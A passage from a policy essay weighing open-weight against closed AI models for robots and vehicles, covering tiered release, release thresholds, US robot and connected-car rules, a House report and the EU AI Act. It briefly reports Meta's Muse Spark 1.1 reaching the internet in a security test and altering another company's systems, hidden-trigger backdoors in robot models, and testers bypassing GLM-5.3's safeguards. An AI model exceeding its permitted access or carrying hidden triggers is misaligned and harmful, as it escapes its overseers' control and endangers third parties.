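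Opponents reply that open release can replace dependence on one company with dependence on another. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argue that Chinese developers offer cheap models partly to make foreign companies depend on them. The committees point out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This is a risk for future versions, but a company can usually keep using a copy it downloaded under the old terms, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

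A pedestrian gains less from competition than a buyer does, because she can't choose whose robot comes down her street. She has more to gain from outside scrutiny of the kind that exposed openpilot's faulty radar rule. The best reply to this argument for open release is that makers can give vetted researchers access to closed models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this case in a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that doesn't sell models. They argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to open, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues cite that report and agree that access for vetted researchers preserves many of those benefits. But a maker can refuse to give researchers access.

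Open weights also let a company keep its data away from the model's developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House committees want American companies to rely less on Chinese models, but they accept that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

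An open model can keep data from its developer, but others may still collect it. An integrator could run an open model inside a robot vacuum and still upload every photograph to its own badly protected server. A vacuum that runs a closed model offline would protect a family's privacy better.

One argument for open release is that companies can use the models without paying the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, both told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, although they still pay to run the models. The wider economic benefit is harder to measure. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy, so they had to infer it from related research, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute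 about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

Cheap models don't necessarily make robots safer. Suppose a free model saves an integrator $2 million. The integrator could spend the money on testing, or it could take $200 off the price of each of 10,000 robots. Free models also bring in companies that couldn't have afforded to train their own, and some of them may not be able to afford proper testing. But the same is true of companies that buy a cheap closed model, so this is a better argument for requiring tests than for restricting the release of weights.

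Finally, supporters value independence from any one vendor. Nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded, but the company may still find the model hard to replace. According to IANS, DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If someone discovered a dangerous fault in a robot's base model, an integrator in DoorDash's position would have to fix the model itself, take its robots out of service for months, or keep running them with the fault.

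### The case for restricting release

People who want restrictions usually begin with the fact that nobody can undo a release. The best reply is that this justifies testing a model before release, and perhaps delaying it, but not necessarily keeping it closed forever. Suppose that d more months of testing have a probability p of finding a fault that would have caused harm H, and that each month of delay costs users a benefit B. Waiting is worthwhile if

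pH > Bd

For example, suppose three months of testing have a 5% chance of preventing €1 million of harm, and each month's delay costs €10,000. Waiting prevents an expected €50,000 of harm and costs €30,000, so the developer should wait. If the chance is only 1%, waiting prevents an expected €10,000 of harm, so the developer should release the model without waiting.

After a while, further tests find fewer new faults, but the losses from delay keep growing. A permanent ban therefore makes sense only if the possible harm is enormous and testing can't rule it out. Some people believe that future models that could help someone make a biological weapon will meet both conditions, though this is harder to believe of a model that controls a robot vacuum cleaner.

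The second main worry is that misuse of open models is hard to monitor. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that capable open models are hard to control; his company sells access to closed ones. Tse and colleagues favour openness, but they also accept that developers can watch for misuse of downloaded models only indirectly, for example by checking altered versions that people publish online.

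Monitoring how a household robot uses a hosted model, though, has a drawback that monitoring a chatbot doesn't, because the host has to receive what the robot's cameras see. A family might reasonably prefer a robot that doesn't let anyone else see into their home. Monitoring is also less necessary when a company runs forty delivery robots with its name on the side, because the authorities can easily find the company. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who privately downloads a robot model to hurt people.

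The argument closest to the interests of third-party users is that a release can make them part of an experiment they never agreed to join. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that unless safeguards and standards improve a great deal, developers will be running an "uncontrolled experiment on the public" with every release.

But pedestrians didn't agree to share the road with closed robotaxis either, or to the risk of a fault that outsiders could have found if the maker had published the weights. Their lack of consent is a good reason to regulate every heavy machine in a public place, whether its model is open or closed. Openness does change the number of companies involved. A regulator can call in the maker of a closed robotaxi and demand changes, but hundreds of companies may have built something on an open model, including some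 the regulator doesn't know about.

Supporters and critics of open release disagree less than they seem to. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for safety checks before publishing it. Much of the practical disagreement is about what a developer should have to show, and to whom, before it releases a model.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. Most models could stay fully open. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without obtaining the weights. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and tests.

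They don't think licence terms can do this job. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Each developer currently decides for itself whether to release a model openly. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the fine-tuned version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

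The main difficulty with tiers is that other developers may not follow them. If OpenAI had decided that gpt-oss was too dangerous to publish, people could soon have downloaded a similar model from someone else. The delay might still have been useful, but tiers work much better if the leading developers in every country follow them, so Özcan and colleagues call for common standards. They also accept that some future models might never be safe to open, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

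### Stricter thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer that plans to publish a model's weights should treat the model as dangerous at a lower level of ability. A host can block users and filter requests, so a hosted model can be somewhat more capable before it poses the same risk. An open model has neither protection, and the developer has to judge it by the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make by fine-tuning it.

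A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Let H be the harm that people would cause with a model if nothing stopped them, and b the share of that harm that the host's controls prevent. The remaining harm is

(1 − b) × H

Suppose society will tolerate a remaining harm of 10 units. If a host prevents 90% of the harm (b = 0.9), it can offer a model with an H of up to 100. For an open model b is zero, so the limit falls to 10. If defenders could use the open weights to halve the harm, the limit would rise to 20. Tse and colleagues make a similar allowance for how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. But they give no figures and recommend an overall judgement, which leaves a developer plenty of room to decide in its own favour.

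They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights with ordinary safety practices and documentation.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

In their framework, Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, because vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights. This gave defenders some time, but outside testers later got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, so the staging did little to limit what attackers eventually received. Tse and colleagues say that the risk left after release depends largely on whether safeguards survive further training, and that current ones often don't.

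### Bringing open models into government review

In August, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticised the Trump administration for apparently leaving open models out of its voluntary safety reviews. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. He opposes a general ban on open models but thinks the government should review them as it reviews closed ones, and ban those that fail.

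MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, gained access to the internet during a security test because of a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to exempt that version from testing for that reason alone.

One objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless, because criminals will strip out its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, for instance through fine-tuning. That is true, but the company hosting a closed model can watch for harmful fine-tuning and close the account. A better reply is that reviewers can test the open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, and judge the release on that basis.

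Others object that nobody can enforce a ban on a file that people can copy. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that only outlaws will have guns if governments ban guns. Files are much easier to copy than guns, but he has a good point about ordinary companies, because most of them download models from large platforms such as Hugging Face and run them on rented servers, and governments can regulate those platforms.

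This kind of enforcement would be less effective for robot models. Someone who wants to run π0 needs only a gaming graphics card, so there may be no cloud provider to refuse them. The robots themselves are easier to regulate, though, because a company can't sell thousands of them in secret.

### An open model for a two-tonne forklift

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that drives a two-tonne forklift. The model could cause the forklift to crush someone, even though the model can't write software or explain how to grow a virus.

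Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer could probably publish the weights straight away. The framework covers only general-purpose models near the frontier of ability. Its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, and a forklift model is unlikely to cross any of them. If the developer used the framework anyway, the model would probably fall in the green zone. The developer would still benefit from reading the framework's warnings about accidents, such as the warning that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

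Özcan and colleagues also wrote their proposal for advanced general-purpose models, but their principle is easier to extend. The developer would have to show that the forklift model was safe before opening it. The trouble is that it can't do this for the model alone, because the danger depends on the machine. The energy of a moving machine is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 40-kilogram delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 45 joules of energy. A 2,000-kilogram forklift at 3 metres per second has 9,000 joules, or 200 times as much. If an integrator fine-tuned the same model for both machines, an error that bruised someone's shin in one case could kill them in the other. The developer could show only that the model had worked safely in a particular machine, at a particular speed and with a particular emergency stop.

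MacCarthy's proposal probably wouldn't cover the forklift either, because the government reviews are meant for highly capable frontier models. If it did, the government would review open and closed models for forklifts in the same way. That would suit the people working beside the forklift, since they are near the same two-tonne machine whichever kind of model runs it.

These proposals were meant for other dangers, so none of them would do much to protect the workers. The workers need somebody to test the finished forklift, limit its speed near people and check that the emergency stop works even when the model is wrong. A government can address these product safety questions without deciding whether anyone may publish weights.

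### Openness, country of origin and safety

Recent government measures are easy to confuse because officials describe nearly all of them as protecting the public. Some depend on whether a model is open, some on where a product comes from, and some on whether it is safe.

| Measure | What decides whether it applies | Does publishing the weights change anything? | Does it require a safety test of the machine? |
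|---|---|---|---|
| US bar on new foreign-made robots | Where the robot is made and the share of American parts | No | No |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Chinese or Russian control of the supplier | Possibly, because it exempts open-source software | No |
| House committees' proposals | Chinese origin of the model | No | No, but they propose evaluating Chinese models |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model's range of uses and the computing power used to train it | Yes, open models have fewer duties | No |
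| EU AI Act, rules for AI in machinery | The AI's role in safety and the type of machine | No | Yes, for machines that need an outside assessment |

In 2024, the US government considered whether to restrict open weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency that advises the president, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended monitoring the risks so that the government could act later if needed. The executive order behind its report covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, so OpenVLA, with 7 billion, would have been too small to be covered. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

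### The American bar on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July, the FCC (2026), the American telecoms regulator, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Equipment on the list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC had to add the devices because the law requires it to list whatever the national security agencies identify.

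The bar covers robots that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds including any docking station, connect to a network and work at a distance from their operator. According to *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bar excludes drones, connected vehicles and arms fixed in one place. It therefore covers delivery robots, humanoids and most robot vacuums, but would not cover the table-mounted arms used in most of the attack experiments.

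The definition mentions AI model weights as part of a robot's software, but the bar applies regardless of who trained them or whether anyone can download them. It depends on where the hardware comes from, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. To avoid the bar, a company must make the robot in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the total cost of parts. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

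Suppose the parts of a delivery robot assembled in Ohio cost $2,000, and $1,400 of that is for American parts. The robot passes until the end of 2028 and fails in 2029, when the required American share rises above 70%. Until then it passes even if it runs a Chinese open-weight model and can't recognise a wheelchair, while a German robot with published code and an excellent safety record fails from the start.

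Security is one argument for the bar. Sidley reports that the agencies relied partly on a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots, a description that matches the flaw in DJI's vacuums. A hostile government might also force a company in its own country to misuse such access. But making robots in America wouldn't prevent mistakes like DJI's. SharkNinja is an American company, and its vacuums had a very similar flaw.

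The bar also serves American industry. A foreign maker that asks the Department of War for an exemption has to state how many people it will hire and how much it will invest in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, which supports the bar, describes it as mainly a security measure but welcomes the protected market it creates for American makers. The foundation hopes they will build secure, affordable and open robots. They might, but companies with fewer competitors have less reason to keep prices low or fix flaws quickly.

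The bar has little immediate effect on the robots in people's homes. People who already own a foreign-made robot can keep using it. The FCC (2026) says in a fact sheet that shops can also keep selling models it had already authorised, and that the bar doesn't affect purchases by the federal government.

Under rules that took effect in December 2025, makers can't modify equipment once it is on the list, even to install a security patch. On its own, the bar would have stopped makers from fixing robots that people already owned. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, lets makers keep sending software and firmware updates to robots authorised before the bar, at least until 1 January 2029.

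The waiver covers updates that reduce harm to consumers, including those that fix flaws or keep a robot working. A retrained model that recognises wheelchairs better would probably qualify, but one that adds new features might not. The FCC may extend the deadline, as it did in May for drones, whose owners would otherwise have lost updates in 2027. The rule is meant to protect consumers, but without an extension it could make them less safe, because a robot vacuum bought this year could lose its security updates after little more than two years.

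### Chinese and Russian software in cars

The US Commerce Department adopted a separate rule for cars in January 2025. As of July 2026, *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, prohibited companies from knowingly importing or selling connected cars that contain certain software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. The rule covers software for communications and automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving for a sustained period. Driver assistance that needs an attentive driver doesn't appear to count as automated driving, but the same car's communications software is still covered.

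Companies had to comply from 17 March 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge, applies the software ban from model year 2027 and a similar ban on communications hardware from model year 2030. Chinese-controlled carmakers can't sell connected cars with the covered software or hardware from model year 2027, even if they build the cars in the United States. BIS has since narrowed the rule a little with three general authorisations, which let importers do certain things without asking permission each time (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*).

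Unlike the robot bar, this rule exempts open-source software whose human-readable source code is fully available, unless a company has modified the software for its own purposes and not shared the result.

It is unclear how this applies to open-weight models. Suppose an American carmaker downloads a Chinese driving model, fine-tunes it and keeps the new weights secret. The definition doesn't mention weights, and people can't read weights the way they read source code. Even if the original model qualified as open source, the carmaker's private version might not. The carmaker could publish its version to be safe, or argue that the new model is its own work and no longer Chinese. BIS gives advisory opinions, and the carmaker should probably ask for one.

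Another exemption lets carmakers keep using Chinese software components supplied before 17 March 2026, but only if no Chinese-controlled company maintains or alters them after that date. If the original supplier fixed a dangerous fault in its component, the fix could make the component illegal in new cars. Someone else would have to write the fix, and might know the software less well.

The rule does have a safety benefit. Carmakers must declare that they have checked their suppliers, and must also keep records of who wrote each proprietary addition to the software. These records could help them find every affected car when a component turns out to be faulty. However, the declarations go to the government, so passengers still won't learn who made the model that drives their car.

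### The House report on Chinese models

The two House committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, so the evidence from companies is about customer service and programming, not vehicles or robots. The report's recommendations have no legal force.

The committees compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They think models could be harder to deal with, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without saying where they came from. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a downloaded model can run on a computer that its Chinese developer can't reach, while a Huawei transmitter stays connected to a network and depends on its maker for updates.

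A downloaded model could still behave badly. The committees warn that Chinese models may have properties that ordinary tests miss, and the experiments with hidden triggers in robot models show that this is technically possible. But a trigger in an American model would be just as hard to find, so an integrator that tests only its Chinese models could miss it.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees make 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, so they object to the models' origin and not to openness.

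Their most useful idea for third-party users is a "bill of materials" that lists the AI models inside a product. When researchers find a flaw in a base model, its users are often hard to trace. If the delivery robot came with such a list, the integrator, the supermarket and an accident investigator could immediately see whether the flaw might affect the robot. Such a list would work equally well for American models.

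The Chinese government may itself restrict some releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. American companies that build on Chinese models might then be unable to get later versions.

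### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has separate rules for open models and product safety. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models fewer duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. These developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that others must provide to regulators and to companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

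An integrator can examine an open model's weights, but under these rules it has no right to the documentation that would explain the model's limits. It would have that right with a closed model.

The lighter treatment ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Robot models are nowhere near this. A common estimate of the operations needed is six for each weight and each piece of text in training. The Llama-2 language model inside OpenVLA has about 7 billion weights and learned from about 2 trillion pieces of text:

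6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

That is less than a hundredth of the threshold, and the later training on robot data added far less. A model that can only move a robot may not count as general-purpose in any case.

Developers above the threshold have to test their models, protect them against theft and track serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Özcan and colleagues note that the code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before an open model is released, because the model is hard to monitor afterwards. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can become responsible for the developer's duties if it changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks.

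The product rules matter more for the forklift. Under the 2024 text, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that EU law requires an outside body to assess. A safety component includes any part whose failure would endanger people, which seems to describe a model that steers a two-tonne forklift. The company selling the system has to manage its risks, keep records, arrange for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure, even if it has an open-source licence.

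The rules have a gap, because manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, and the AI in those machines may not count as high-risk. The dates are also uncertain, because the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025. Manufacturers should check the current text before relying on the original.

Most of these requirements apply to cars only indirectly, because the Act requires the EU to take them into account when it writes the technical rules for approving vehicles. A passenger in a European robotaxi therefore depends mainly on those rules, which apply whether the carmaker trained its own closed model or downloaded an open-weight one.
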